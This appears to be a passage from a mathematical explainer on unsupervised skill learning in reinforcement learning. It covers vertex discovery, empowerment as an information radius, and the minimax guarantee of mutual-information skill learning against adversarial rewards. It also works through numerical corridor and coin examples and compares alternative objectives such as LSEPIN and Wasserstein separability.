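A small change to the corridor has the same effect. Suppose the agent cannot leave an end cell. When it tries to wait in the middle cell, it stays there with probability 0.9 and otherwise slides into either end cell with equal probability. Waiting then has the state distribution $(0.237, 0.526, 0.237)$. The other two vertices are go-left and go-right, as before.

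When go-left and go-right have equal probability, each is again 0.62 nats from their average. Waiting is only 0.57 nats from that average, so these probabilities are optimal and waiting gets zero probability. Giving all three policies equal probability would lower the mutual information to 0.52 nats.

*No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e* (2012) proves that every input of a capacity-achieving distribution has probability below $1-1/e$, or about 63%. If only two skills have nonzero probability, each must therefore have between about 37% and 63%.

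### Rewards that the learned skills miss

Waiting is still the best policy for some rewards. With a reward of 1 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere, it earns 0.526, while each learned skill earns 0.1. If each cell's reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, waiting is optimal about 22% of the time. An agent that adapts by picking its best learned skill is suboptimal whenever waiting is optimal.

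The gap can be much larger in bigger environments. With $|A|$ actions there are up to $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, and Eysenbach and colleagues give an example in which each one is a separate vertex. For a 5×5 grid with five actions, the limit is about $3\times10^{17}$ vertices, against 25 skills. They conclude that MISL does not in general solve the vertex discovery problem and that, for every optimal policy it finds, it may miss exponentially many others. The actual number of vertices can be far below the limit, as in the corridor, which has 27 deterministic policies but three vertices. The number of missed vertices also doesn't measure lost return, since a missed vertex may be very close to a learned one.

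Maximizing the mutual information between the label and the state-action pair, instead of the state alone, raises the limit on the number of skills from $|S|$ to $|S|\cdot|A|$, but it may not reach more vertices of the state polytope. The new skills are vertices of the state-action polytope, and these may not be vertices of the state polytope, as with moving back and forth in the corridor. In a numerical example from Eysenbach and colleagues with three states and four actions, the state polytope has six vertices, and maximizing either objective finds three of them.

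Another simple method is to train one policy for each state-action pair, with a reward of 1 for that pair and 0 for everything else. Eysenbach and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, two actions, deterministic dynamics, $\gamma=0.5$ and a uniformly random start. In it, no policy that is optimal for one of these indicator rewards is also optimal for a reward of 1 in either state 1 or state 2. An agent can collect that reward by staying in either state, but each policy is trained to repeat one particular transition.

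Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no tractable algorithm that solves the vertex discovery problem exactly. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, pointed out that a method already existed in research on agents with several objectives. The method finds a *convex coverage set*, which contains an optimal policy for every way of weighting the objectives. If being in each state counts as a separate objective, the weights are a reward function, and a convex coverage set covers the vertices. Their algorithm builds the set one policy at a time, choosing each new weighting to train on based on the policies it has so far.

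This settles whether an algorithm exists, but any exact solution needs a policy for every vertex, and there may be exponentially many vertices. An incomplete set of policies is still useful, and Alegre and colleagues prove a bound on how far from optimal the agent can be with one.

### Empowerment as an information radius

All of this concerns a single start state. Ji and colleagues apply the same geometry to every state and compare the results. Their central theorem states that the empowerment of a state, in the sense of the capacity available there, is the information radius of its reachable set:

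$$\mathcal E(s)=\min_q\;\max_{\rho\in P(s)}D(\rho\,\|\,q).$$

The best $q$ is the average of the optimal skills, so it is itself reachable, even though the minimum is over all distributions. Ji and colleagues also prove a version for continuous state spaces, where empowerment can be infinite. If it is finite, there is still a unique centre, and almost every skill in an optimal collection is an extreme point, the counterpart of a vertex.

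The formula implies that if everything reachable from one state is also reachable from another, the second state has at least as much empowerment. Most pairs of states can't be compared this way. From the left end of the original corridor, the agent can spend all its time in the left cell, which it can't do from the middle. The middle still has the larger radius, 0.87 nats against 0.78, because an agent going from the left end to the right end has to spend 0.19 of its discounted time on the way.

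The theorem shows that a highly empowered state has a reachable set with a large radius. Ji and colleagues describe such states as "central", but the centre in the theorem is a distribution over future states, and the state itself need not be in the middle of anything.

A 5×5 gridworld illustrates the difference between this and physical position. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and there is a key at the top. Parts of the room on either side are closed to an agent without the key. The agent can move, stay put, and pick up or put down the key at the top square. The state includes whether the agent has the key, so the same square counts as two states with different reachable sets.

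Listing all the vertices would be impractical, so Ji and colleagues sample them. For each start state, they draw 1,000 random reward functions and solve for the optimal state distribution of each one, which is almost always a vertex. They then run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the vertices they found. Missing vertices can only lower the result, so it is a lower bound on the state's empowerment.

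Finally, they train an agent with these empowerment values as its reward. Starting at the bottom of the hallway, the agent passes through the grid's central square, picks up the key at the top, then returns to the central square and stays there. Without the key, the agent could still reach the closed areas by fetching it first, but every such plan would begin with the same trip to the top of the hallway. The time spent on that trip doesn't help an observer tell the plans apart. An agent that already has the key can immediately set off for any part of the room.

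## From the coding theorem to a guarantee against adversarial rewards

The capacity–redundancy theorem equates the empowerment of the start state with the information radius of its reachable set, but it does not involve rewards. The main theorem of Eysenbach and colleagues, presented at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations, adds them by showing that a behaviour's divergence from the agent's starting point equals the loss an adversary can impose on the agent by rewarding that behaviour.

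### The game

The agent first commits to an initial state distribution $\rho$ in $P(s)$. An adversary who knows $\rho$ then picks any reward function $r$. Finally the agent, which now knows $r$, adapts to a new distribution $\rho'$ in $P(s)$ and pays the regularized regret

$$\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+\in P(s)}\rho^+\cdot r-\rho'\cdot r}_{\text{regret}}\;+\;D(\rho'\,\|\,\rho).$$

Let $A(\rho,r)$ be the smallest total the agent can achieve by its choice of $\rho'$. The theorem states that

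$$\min_{\rho\in P(s)}\;\max_{r}\;A(\rho,r)\;=\;\max_{p(z)}I(s;z),$$

and that the best $\rho$ is the average state distribution of the skills that maximize the mutual information.

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the divergence term can be read as either the effort of learning the new task or a precaution against overfitting when the agent has seen only a few noisy samples of the reward. Under both readings, one unit of reward counts as much as one nat of divergence.

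We can turn the two coins from the data-compression example into a small environment with two states, heads and tails. The agent starts in tails. At each step, it either chooses tails as its next state or tosses a biased coin, which puts it in heads with probability 5/9 and in tails otherwise. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that always tosses spends exactly half of its discounted time in heads, and one that never tosses spends none. With heads listed first, the reachable set is the line segment from $(0,1)$ to $(1/2,1/2)$, whose ends are the trick coin and the fair coin. MISL therefore learns two skills, "never toss" with probability 3/5 and "always toss" with probability 2/5. Their weighted average is $(1/5,4/5)$ and their mutual information is 0.223 nats.

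Suppose the agent starts from that average and the adversary sets a reward of 0.916 in heads and −0.470 in tails. The best reachable behaviour is to always toss, which earns 0.223. The agent can adapt all the way to it, part of the way, or not at all:

| Share of time in heads after adapting | Regret | Divergence from the start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.416 | 0 | 0.416 |
| 0.35 | 0.208 | 0.061 | 0.269 |
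| 0.50 (always toss) | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Adapting fully to the reward gives the agent its lowest loss, which equals the capacity. According to the theorem, this starting point is the only one from which no reward function can push the loss above 0.223.

### The proof

Fix a start $\rho$ and a reward $r$. The best reachable return does not depend on how the agent adapts, so the agent only has to minimize $D(\rho'\|\rho)-\rho'\cdot r$. If it could adapt to any distribution whatsoever, the solution would be to reweight the start by the exponential of the reward:

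$$\rho_r(s)=\frac{\rho(s)\,e^{r(s)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_s\rho(s)\,e^{r(s)}.$$

Eysenbach and colleagues derive this with the calculus of variations. There is also a proof without calculus, based on an identity that *Information on trajectories* (2026) states in a more general form. For every $\rho'$,

$$D(\rho'\,\|\,\rho)-\rho'\cdot r\;=\;D(\rho'\,\|\,\rho_r)-\ln Z.$$

Substituting the definition of $\rho_r$ into the right side verifies it. The divergence is the only term on that side that depends on $\rho'$, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when $\rho'=\rho_r$.

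The second step puts this solution back into the cost. The minimum is $-\ln Z$, so the agent pays

$$\max_{\rho^+\in P(s)}\rho^+\cdot r\;-\;\ln\sum_s\rho(s)\,e^{r(s)}.$$

The logarithm is a kind of average that gives more weight to high rewards. It lies between the return of $\rho$ without adaptation and the largest reward in any state $\rho$ visits, and it measures how well the agent can do from $\rho$ after subtracting the penalty for adapting.

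In the third step, the adversary chooses the reward. The cost already contains a maximum over $\rho^+$, and the order of two maximizations doesn't matter. The adversary may therefore pick a target behaviour $\rho^+$ first, and then the reward that makes this target most expensive. Setting $\rho'=\rho^+$ in the identity and rearranging gives

$$\rho^+\cdot r-\ln Z\;=\;D(\rho^+\,\|\,\rho)-D(\rho^+\,\|\,\rho_r).$$

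The last term is what the adversary loses by choosing an imperfect reward. It disappears if the reweighted start is exactly the target, which requires

$$r(s)=\ln\frac{\rho^+(s)}{\rho(s)}+b.$$

The constant $b$ is arbitrary because it changes every return by the same amount. In the example, the two rewards used above are $\ln(0.5/0.2)=0.916$ and $\ln(0.5/0.8)=-0.470$. Adding 0.470 to both gives $\ln 4=1.386$ in heads and 0 in tails, and this reward is exactly as bad for the agent as the original.

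The fourth step collects the result. Against a given target, the adversary can achieve $D(\rho^+\|\rho)$, so it picks the target with the largest divergence and the agent picks the start that makes this largest divergence as small as possible:

$$\min_{\rho}\max_{\rho^+\in P(s)}D(\rho^+\,\|\,\rho).$$

This is the information radius of the reachable set, which equals the maximum mutual information by the capacity–redundancy theorem. The agent's start has to be reachable, but this requirement doesn't increase the radius, because the centre is the average of the skills and is therefore reachable itself.

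### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

The second to fourth steps prove a known formula along the way. For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sup_r\Big\{p\cdot r-\ln\sum_s q(s)\,e^{r(s)}\Big\}.$$

Rodríguez Gálvez's *The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker-Varadhan lemma* attributes the formula to a 1975 paper by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. Skoglund's *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning* proves it with the same identity that gives the adversary's loss in the third step. In most uses of the formula, $r$ is a test function for distinguishing $p$ from $q$. Here $r$ is a reward function, and the function that best distinguishes the target from the start is the reward that causes the agent the greatest loss.

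The first step relies on a companion formula, which Rodríguez Gálvez traces to Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics:

$$\ln\sum_s q(s)\,e^{r(s)}=\max_{p}\big\{p\cdot r-D(p\,\|\,q)\big\}.$$

The names vary between authors. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) lists the two formulas under the two names, whereas *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) calls the second formula Donsker–Varadhan. It also gives a version that minimizes the expected value of a function plus a divergence. Setting that function to $-r$ gives the agent's adaptation problem.

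Rodríguez Gálvez shows that the two formulas are duals. The convex conjugate of a function $f$ is $f^*(r)=\max_p\{p\cdot r-f(p)\}$, the most by which the linear function $p\cdot r$ exceeds $f(p)$. Taking the conjugate twice returns the original function if that function is convex and meets a mild continuity condition. In the game, the agent's adaptation amounts to taking the conjugate of the divergence, and the adversary's choice of reward amounts to taking the conjugate of the result.

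The worst-case total equals the divergence that penalizes adaptation, so the theorem can cover all possible rewards without any reward appearing in its answer. That answer is a mutual information because Eysenbach and colleagues chose a KL divergence as the penalty.

### What the worst rewards look like

When the agent starts from the average of the skills, $\bar\rho$, and the adversary targets skill $z$, the worst reward has a simple interpretation. By Bayes' rule,

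$$\ln\frac{\rho(s\mid z)}{\bar\rho(s)}=\ln\frac{p(z\mid s)}{p(z)}.$$

The right side compares the probability of skill $z$ after an observer sees state $s$ with its probability before. States that reveal the skill therefore have a high reward. In the example, the observer initially gives "always toss" a probability of 0.4. Seeing heads raises this probability to 1, so the reward is $\ln(1/0.4)=0.916$. Seeing tails lowers it to 0.25, so the reward is $\ln(0.25/0.4)=-0.470$.

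The mutual information is the average of this log-ratio over skills and the states they visit. Skill learning in effect trains each skill to score highly with the log-ratio as its reward, and the adversary can later use the same reward against the average. Since all skills are equally far from the average, each gives the adversary an equally bad reward.

### The constraint missing from the first step

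The theorem requires that some policy can produce the adapted distribution. The proof drops this requirement in its first step, where it reweights the initial distribution from which adaptation begins by the exponential of the reward. Often no policy can produce the resulting distribution.

The problem appears in the two-state environment as soon as the reward is large. Suppose the agent starts from the average and the adversary sets a reward of $k$ in heads and 0 in tails. The table compares the cost formula from the second step with the lowest cost that the agent can actually achieve:

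| Reward in heads | Share of heads after reweighting | Cost by the formula | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 1.386 | 0.50 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.177 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.83 | −0.072 | 0.223 |

No policy spends more than half its time in heads, so the last two rows describe an impossible adaptation. In the last row, the formula gives a negative cost because it uses a higher return than any policy can reach. The identity from the first step shows that a constrained agent should choose the reachable $\rho'$ with the smallest divergence $D(\rho'\|\rho_r)$ from the impossible optimum, and that the formula underestimates the cost by exactly this divergence. With a reward of 3, the error is 0.295 nats.

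The formula is therefore wrong for many individual rewards, but the value of the game survives. Two bounds show this for any start $\rho$.

For the upper bound, take any reward and let $\rho^+$ be a reachable distribution that is optimal for it. The agent can always adapt to $\rho^+$, which gives zero regret and a divergence penalty of $D(\rho^+\|\rho)$. So for any reward, the smallest achievable sum of regret and penalty is at most the largest divergence of any reachable distribution from $\rho$.

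For the lower bound, let the adversary pick the reachable distribution $\rho^+$ that is furthest from $\rho$ and set $r=\ln(\rho^+/\rho)$. Under this reward, the unconstrained solution is $\rho^+$, which is reachable, so the constraint makes no difference and the agent pays at least $D(\rho^+\|\rho)$. It would pay more if some other reachable $\rho''$ earned a higher return than the target, but this can't happen, because

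$$\rho''\cdot r=D(\rho''\,\|\,\rho)-D(\rho''\,\|\,\rho^+)\;\le\;D(\rho^+\,\|\,\rho)=\rho^+\cdot r.$$

The inequality holds because nothing reachable is further from $\rho$ than $\rho^+$. Together the bounds give, for every start,

$$\max_r A(\rho,r)=\max_{\rho^+\in P(s)}D(\rho^+\,\|\,\rho),$$

and the fourth step goes through as before.

The constraint changes which rewards are worst. The published proof finds a single worst reward for each target, apart from the constant. With the constraint, every heads reward of 1.386 or more is equally bad in the two-state environment, because the agent moves all the way to "always toss" and a larger reward cannot move it any further.

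More generally, when a reward has one vertex as its unique optimum, scaling the reward up moves the agent's best response toward that vertex, because any remaining regret grows with the scale. The cost then approaches the vertex's divergence from the start. If that vertex is one of the furthest, an ordinary reward at a large enough scale is about as bad as the log-ratio. The worst case is therefore less contrived than the log-ratio suggests, since strong rewards for simple tasks, such as reaching the left end of the corridor, can come close to it.

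This also explains why the worst case is finite, unlike the worst-case regret of an agent that cannot adapt. An adapting agent can always move to the optimum, and the divergence penalty for doing so doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

### Rewards of minus infinity

The log-ratio is not always a valid reward. The skill "never toss" spends no time in heads, so the worst reward for this target would be $\ln(0/0.2)$ in heads, which is minus infinity. The adversary can only approach this with finite penalties. With a reward of 0.223 in tails and −2 in heads, the agent's loss is 0.196. With −5 in heads, it is 0.222. Under any finite penalty, the agent can reduce its loss slightly by spending a tiny part of its time in heads, because this lowers the divergence.

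The maximum over rewards is then a limit that no finite reward function attains. In the two-state environment this affects only one of the two targets, and the reward for "always toss" reaches the full 0.223. In the corridor it affects all three, since each skill leaves at least one cell unvisited. The adversary can therefore get as close to 0.873 nats as it likes there, but can't reach it.

The usual statements of the Donsker–Varadhan formula allow for this. Rodríguez Gálvez reproduces the original argument, which clips the ratio $\rho^+/\rho$ to $[1/n, n]$, so that the reward stays between $-\ln n$ and $\ln n$, and then lets $n$ grow. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) states the formula as a supremum over bounded functions. One can also allow rewards of minus infinity, as *Information on trajectories* in effect does, because a distribution that visits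 a state with such a reward is never optimal.

Zeros in the start are much more serious than zeros in the target. Suppose the agent starts from "never toss". Any adaptation that visits heads has an infinite divergence from this start, so the agent keeps its starting policy. A reward of $k$ in heads then causes a regret of $k/2$, and the adversary can make $k$ arbitrarily large. Any start that rules out a reachable state has the same problem. The average of the optimal skills avoids this problem because the largest divergence from it is the capacity, which is finite.

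### What the theorem guarantees

The repaired argument gives the worst-case cost of every start, so it also allows comparisons between preparations. For the corridor, with the agent beginning in the middle cell:

| Initial behaviour | Furthest reachable behaviour | Worst-case cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three optimal skills | All three skills, equally far | 0.87 |
| Equal time in all three cells | Staying in the middle | 1.10 |
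| Coin toss between go-left and go-right | Staying in the middle | 2.30 |
| Any one skill alone | Another skill | Unbounded |

The guarantee applies to the first row, where the skills are mixed with their optimal probabilities. To start from this mixture, the agent can draw a label with those probabilities and run the corresponding skill, or follow the equivalent policy without labels. In the two-state environment, that policy tosses with probability 0.4 at every step.

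An algorithm that finds the right skills but fixes their probabilities at the wrong values loses part of the guarantee. If the agent in the two-state environment chooses between its skills with equal probability, its average state distribution is $(1/4,3/4)$ and its worst-case cost rises from 0.223 to 0.288 nats.

The advantage over simpler preparations can also be modest. If the agent can spend equal time in every state, starting from that policy has a worst-case cost of at most $\ln|S|$, the same limit as for the uniform code. For a grid of 25 cells the limit is 3.22 nats, so learning skills can lower the worst-case cost by at most that much. In many environments, though, no policy can visit all states equally.

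The guarantee doesn't apply to individual skills. In the two-state environment, adapting from "always toss" can take up to 0.693 nats, about three times the maximum from the average, and adapting from "never toss" has no upper limit. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that one of the learned skills will be good enough when the reward arrives. In the corridor where waiting sometimes fails, neither skill is optimal for the rewards that favour waiting. This is consistent with the theorem because the agent in the game may adapt to any reachable behaviour, not only its skills. Waiting is closer to the average than either skill is, so adapting to it from there takes fewer nats than adapting to either skill.

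Eysenbach and colleagues draw the same distinction. They think their results support using the average as an initialization but cast doubt on using the skills themselves to solve new tasks. Ji and colleagues need a separate theorem for an agent that can change its state distribution only by picking one of its pre-trained skills. In *Task Adaptation from Skills* (2024), Yang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that how well the learned skills can initialize a policy for a later task depends on how diverse and separable the skills are. These are properties of the whole collection and can't be determined from the average alone.

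The minimax theorem also doesn't support every method that uses empowerment for pre-training. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* cites it as showing that maximizing mutual information produces a good initialization, and argues that a single policy without a skill label should benefit from one too. The theorem does allow the initialization to be a single policy without a label, but the method rewards empowerment directly, which in general leads to a different state distribution from the theorem's. In the corridor, such a policy would stay in the middle cell, where empowerment is highest. Its worst case is unbounded because it never visits either end. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the method's reported gains in learning speed.

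## How the guarantee changes with the model of adaptation

According to the theorem, an agent should start from the average of the skills if it knows the whole reward function and is penalized for every nat by which its state distribution moves. If the agent adapts differently, another starting point is often better.

### A natural-gradient step on state distributions

Ordinary gradient ascent changes a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return fastest per unit of parameter change. The trouble is that a small change in parameters can alter behaviour a lot or hardly at all. Natural gradient ascent instead limits how far each step moves a probability distribution. If that distribution is the state distribution, the return is $\rho\cdot r$ and its gradient with respect to $\rho$ is simply $r$. A step of size $\eta$ then solves

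$$\max_{\rho'}\;\big\{\eta\,\rho'\cdot r-D(\rho'\,\|\,\rho)\big\}.$$

With $\eta=1$ this is the agent's adaptation problem in the theorem, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe their penalty as equivalent to one such step.

The paper also calls this model idealized. To take the step exactly, the agent has to know the reward in states it has never visited, and how each change to its policy would affect which states it visits. A real agent collects samples, estimates from them which parameter changes would help, makes a small change and repeats. The standard natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by the change in action probabilities. This measure doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, so it is much easier to estimate.

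Measuring adaptation by changes in actions rather than states changes which initial policy is best. In the two-state environment, the average of the skills corresponds to tossing the coin with probability 0.4 at every step. "Always toss" and "never toss" are both 0.223 nats from this average in state distribution, but $-\ln 0.4=0.916$ and $-\ln 0.6=0.511$ nats from it in action probabilities. A policy that tosses with probability 0.5 is 0.693 nats from both in action probabilities, so its worst-case distance is smaller than the average's. Eysenbach and colleagues expect that preparing an agent to adapt in parameter space may require a modified mutual-information objective.

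### Changing the weight on the penalty

The theorem counts one unit of reward as equal to one nat, which looks arbitrary. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda D(\rho'\,\|\,\rho)$ instead, for some positive $\lambda$. This corresponds to a step of size $1/\lambda$. Write $A_\lambda(\rho,r)$ for the agent's lowest total cost. Taking $\lambda$ out as a common factor leaves the original problem with a rescaled reward:

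$$A_\lambda(\rho,r)=\lambda\,A(\rho,\,r/\lambda).$$

An adversary that can choose any reward function can also choose any rescaled one, so the worst case from every start is $\lambda$ times what it was before. The value of the game becomes $\lambda C$, and the best start doesn't change. In the two-state environment, the value is 0.022 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 2.23 with $\lambda=10$, and the best start is $(1/5,4/5)$ in both cases.

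When rewards are unbounded, $r/\lambda$ covers the same range for every $\lambda$, so the weight $\lambda$ that converts nats into reward doesn't affect which start is best. If rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, that range changes with $\lambda$, and the weight does affect which start is best.

### Bounded rewards

Take rewards between 0 and 1 and an agent that cannot adapt at all. The adversary picks a target $\rho^+$ and a reward to maximize $(\rho^+-\rho)\cdot r$. The best reward for this is 1 wherever the target spends more time than the start does, and 0 elsewhere. The worst-case regret is then

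$$\max_{\rho^+\in P(s)}\sum_s\max\{\rho^+(s)-\rho(s),\,0\},$$

which is the largest total variation distance from the start to any reachable distribution. Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

In the two-state environment, the average of the skills spends 1/5 of its time in heads, so it is 0.20 from "never toss" and 0.30 from "always toss". The best start spends 1/4 of its time in heads and is 0.25 from both, so the worst-case regret falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The difference is smaller in the corridor, where the average of the skills has a worst-case regret of 0.609 and the best start, $(0.3,0.4,0.3)$, has 0.600.

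Without adaptation, the average of the skills is no longer the best starting point, but the capacity $C$ still limits its worst-case regret. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence, so the regret is at most $\sqrt{C/2}$. This bound is 0.33 in the two-state environment and 0.66 in the corridor.

At the other extreme, adaptation carries no penalty. The agent moves to the optimal policy for any reward, so its regret is zero wherever it starts, and preparation makes no difference.

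Between these extremes, the best start in the two-state environment shifts gradually as $\lambda$ grows:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$, rewards in [0, 1] | Best share of time in heads | Worst-case total from the best start | Worst-case total from the average of the skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.161 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.292 |
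| No adaptation | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.300 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, a reward of 1 offsets ten nats. The agent adapts fully to any strong reward, and the limit on rewards hardly matters. With $\lambda=1$, the average of the skills is already about a quarter worse than the best start. The recommendation to start from the average therefore suits agents whose penalty for adapting is small relative to the rewards.

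### Duality for other losses

Total variation distance has no obvious connection with channels, so a version of the capacity–redundancy theorem may not hold for it. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extend the theorem to general losses. In their setting, a decision maker chooses an act $a$, nature reveals an outcome $x$, and the decision maker loses $L(x,a)$. Each loss has a generalized entropy $H(p)$, the lowest expected loss that someone who knows the distribution $p$ can achieve. The discrepancy of an act from $p$ is its expected loss minus $H(p)$, which is the extra expected loss from not knowing $p$. If the loss is code length, $H$ is Shannon entropy and the discrepancy is the KL divergence.

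A decision maker who faces a family of distributions $p_\theta$ can look for the act with the smallest worst-case discrepancy. Under regularity conditions, the order of play again makes no difference. The value equals

$$\max_w\Big\{H(\bar p_w)-\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,H(p_\theta)\Big\},$$

where $\bar p_w$ is the mixture. For code length, the expression in braces is the mutual information. For any other loss, it is the average amount by which learning $\theta$ lowers the loss.

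The agent that cannot adapt fits this pattern. Let the outcome be a reward function, the act a state distribution and the loss $-\rho\cdot r$. The discrepancy is then the regret. Writing $V(r)=\max_{\rho\in P(s)}\rho\cdot r$ for the best return and $\bar r_w$ for the average reward function under weights $w$, the duality becomes

$$\min_\rho\max_r\text{regret}(\rho,r)=\max_w\Big\{\sum_r w(r)\,V(r)-V(\bar r_w)\Big\}.$$

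The right side compares two agents, one that learns the reward before choosing a policy and one that knows only the weights. In the two-state environment, suppose a reward of 1 is equally likely to be in heads or in tails. The informed agent earns 0.5 when the reward is in heads and 1 when it is in tails, for an average of 0.75. The uninformed agent earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. The difference, 0.25, equals the worst-case regret of the best start. A duality still holds, but with the return an agent gains from knowing the reward in place of Shannon information.

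Grünwald and Dawid's work also gives a reason to spread visits as evenly as possible. If the agent is scored by total code length rather than the excess, the best start is the reachable distribution with the highest entropy. In the two-state environment, this is "always toss", which has a code length of 0.693 nats in either state, while the average of the skills has a worst-case code length of 0.916 nats. Mutual-information skill learning subtracts the part of the length that is unavoidable even for a designer who knows the source, so it gives less weight to behaviours that are themselves spread out.

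Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral on whether anyone should use minimax criteria, and they note that all such criteria have problems of their own.

### Starting from the closest skill

Yang and colleagues raise a practical objection to the theorem. Most MISL algorithms begin adapting from one of the learned skills, not from the average, so a guarantee about the average doesn't explain why they work. Yang and colleagues instead let the agent start from whichever skill is closest to the optimal behaviour. Their worst-case adaptation cost is

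$$\text{WAC}=\max_r\;\min_z\;D\big(\rho(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\rho^+_r\big),$$

where $\rho^+_r$ is the optimal state distribution for $r$.

Yang and colleagues use the divergence from the skill to the target, whereas the theorem uses the divergence from the target to the start. In the corridor where waiting sometimes fails, the missed vertex is waiting. The divergence between go-left and waiting is 1.04 nats in Yang and colleagues' direction but infinite in the theorem's, because waiting visits the right-hand cell and go-left never does. Yang and colleagues' divergence is infinite for all skills when each one visits some state that the optimal policy avoids.

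Their analysis rests on the identity from the coding theorem. If the skills maximize mutual information and have average $\bar\rho$, then for any target,

$$\sum_z p(z)\,D\big(\rho(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\rho^+_r\big)=C+D(\bar\rho\,\|\,\rho^+_r).$$

For a given target, the right side is the same for every optimal collection, because they all have the same average. If the skill furthest from the target has a large probability, it accounts for much of this fixed total, and the other skills must on average be closer. Calling the furthest skill $z_f$,

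$$\min_z D\big(\rho(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\rho^+_r\big)\;\le\;\frac{C+D(\bar\rho\,\|\,\rho^+_r)-p(z_f)\,D\big(\rho(\cdot\mid z_f)\,\|\,\rho^+_r\big)}{1-p(z_f)}.$$

Yang and colleagues propose a measure called LSEPIN (least separability and informativeness) to favour collections in which no skill has a tiny probability. For each skill, they compute the mutual information between the visited state and a yes-or-no variable for whether that skill is running. LSEPIN is the smallest of these values. A low value means that there is at least one skill for which an observer who sees the state can hardly tell whether it is running.

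The environment with three rooms and six actions gives an example, since several sets of three actions achieve capacity there. Two of them, with $\gamma=0.9$, compare as follows:

| Skills (probabilities of the three rooms) | Probability of each skill | Mutual information | LSEPIN | Upper bound on WAC | Actual WAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.181 | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.187 |
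| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.42, 0.11, 0.47 | 0.181 | 0.022 | 0.36 | 0.198 |

The balanced set has four times the LSEPIN and a clearly lower bound, but its actual cost is only about 5% lower. Yang and colleagues prove a result about the bound. Among optimal collections that share a skill, a higher value for that skill means it has a higher probability, which lowers the bound for the targets furthest from it. To extend this from single skills to LSEPIN, they also assume that all targets are equally far from the average and that the furthest skills have a common minimum distance. They argue that these assumptions are reasonable when the state space is large.

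They also show that maximising mutual information can fail to produce diverse skills when an algorithm draws its labels uniformly. In an environment with three states, four vertices are equally far from the centre, and the algorithm has four labels. The uniform average of the skills has to equal the centre. This happens only if two labels share one vertex and the other two share another, so the agent has two different skills instead of four.

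### Replacing KL divergence with Wasserstein distance

LSEPIN can only help choose among collections that maximize mutual information, so it leaves out any vertex closer to the average than the skills are. To reach those vertices, Yang and colleagues replace KL divergence with Wasserstein distance. Given a distance between states, Wasserstein distance is the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality, and stays finite when two distributions share no states. In the corridor, go-left and go-right are 1.8 cells apart, and each is 0.9 cells from staying in the middle.

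Their first objective, WSEP (Wasserstein separability), is the sum of the distances between all pairs of learned skills. They prove that maximizing it puts every skill at a vertex. The skills don't have to be equally far from a common centre, so WSEP can find vertices that MISL misses, but it may learn the same vertex twice.

The proof assumes that the distance is strictly convex, but the ordinary Wasserstein distance is not. As a result, once the agent in the corridor has learned go-left and go-right, the distances from any third behaviour to those two add up to exactly 1.8 cells. So staying in the middle, choosing an end by coin toss and repeating go-left all score the same.

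A second result gives an upper bound on the mean distance from the undiscovered vertices to their nearest learned skill. The nearest skill is at most as far away as the average skill, and if the total distance between vertices and skills is fixed, skills that are farther from each other are closer on average to the undiscovered vertices. The printed bound also multiplies WSEP by the number of skills minus one, which doesn't follow from the proof. For example, if four rooms are equally far apart and three of them have one skill each, the printed bound is negative, but the distance from the fourth room to its nearest skill is positive.

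Even with the correct bound, a higher WSEP isn't always better. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along the integers and learns two skills. To maximize WSEP, it would run as far as possible in both directions and end up far from any ordinary task. *Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* describes a similar problem with methods that reward exploration, where a four-legged robot can cover a lot of ground by rolling in different directions without learning any other behaviour.

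PWSEP (projected WSEP) adds skills one at a time, each chosen to maximize its Wasserstein distance from the set of all mixtures of the earlier skills. An undiscovered vertex is never a mixture of other reachable distributions, so its distance is positive. The maximum is at a vertex, except for ties, which the algorithm has to break. Yang and colleagues prove that PWSEP finds all $|V|$ vertices in $|V|$ rounds. In the corridor, after learning go-left and go-right, it picks staying in the middle, which is 0.9 cells from every mixture of the two.

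This solves the vertex discovery problem with no surplus policies, whereas Yang and colleagues point out that Alegre and colleagues' method may also return policies on edges and faces. However, the proof requires an exact maximum in every round.

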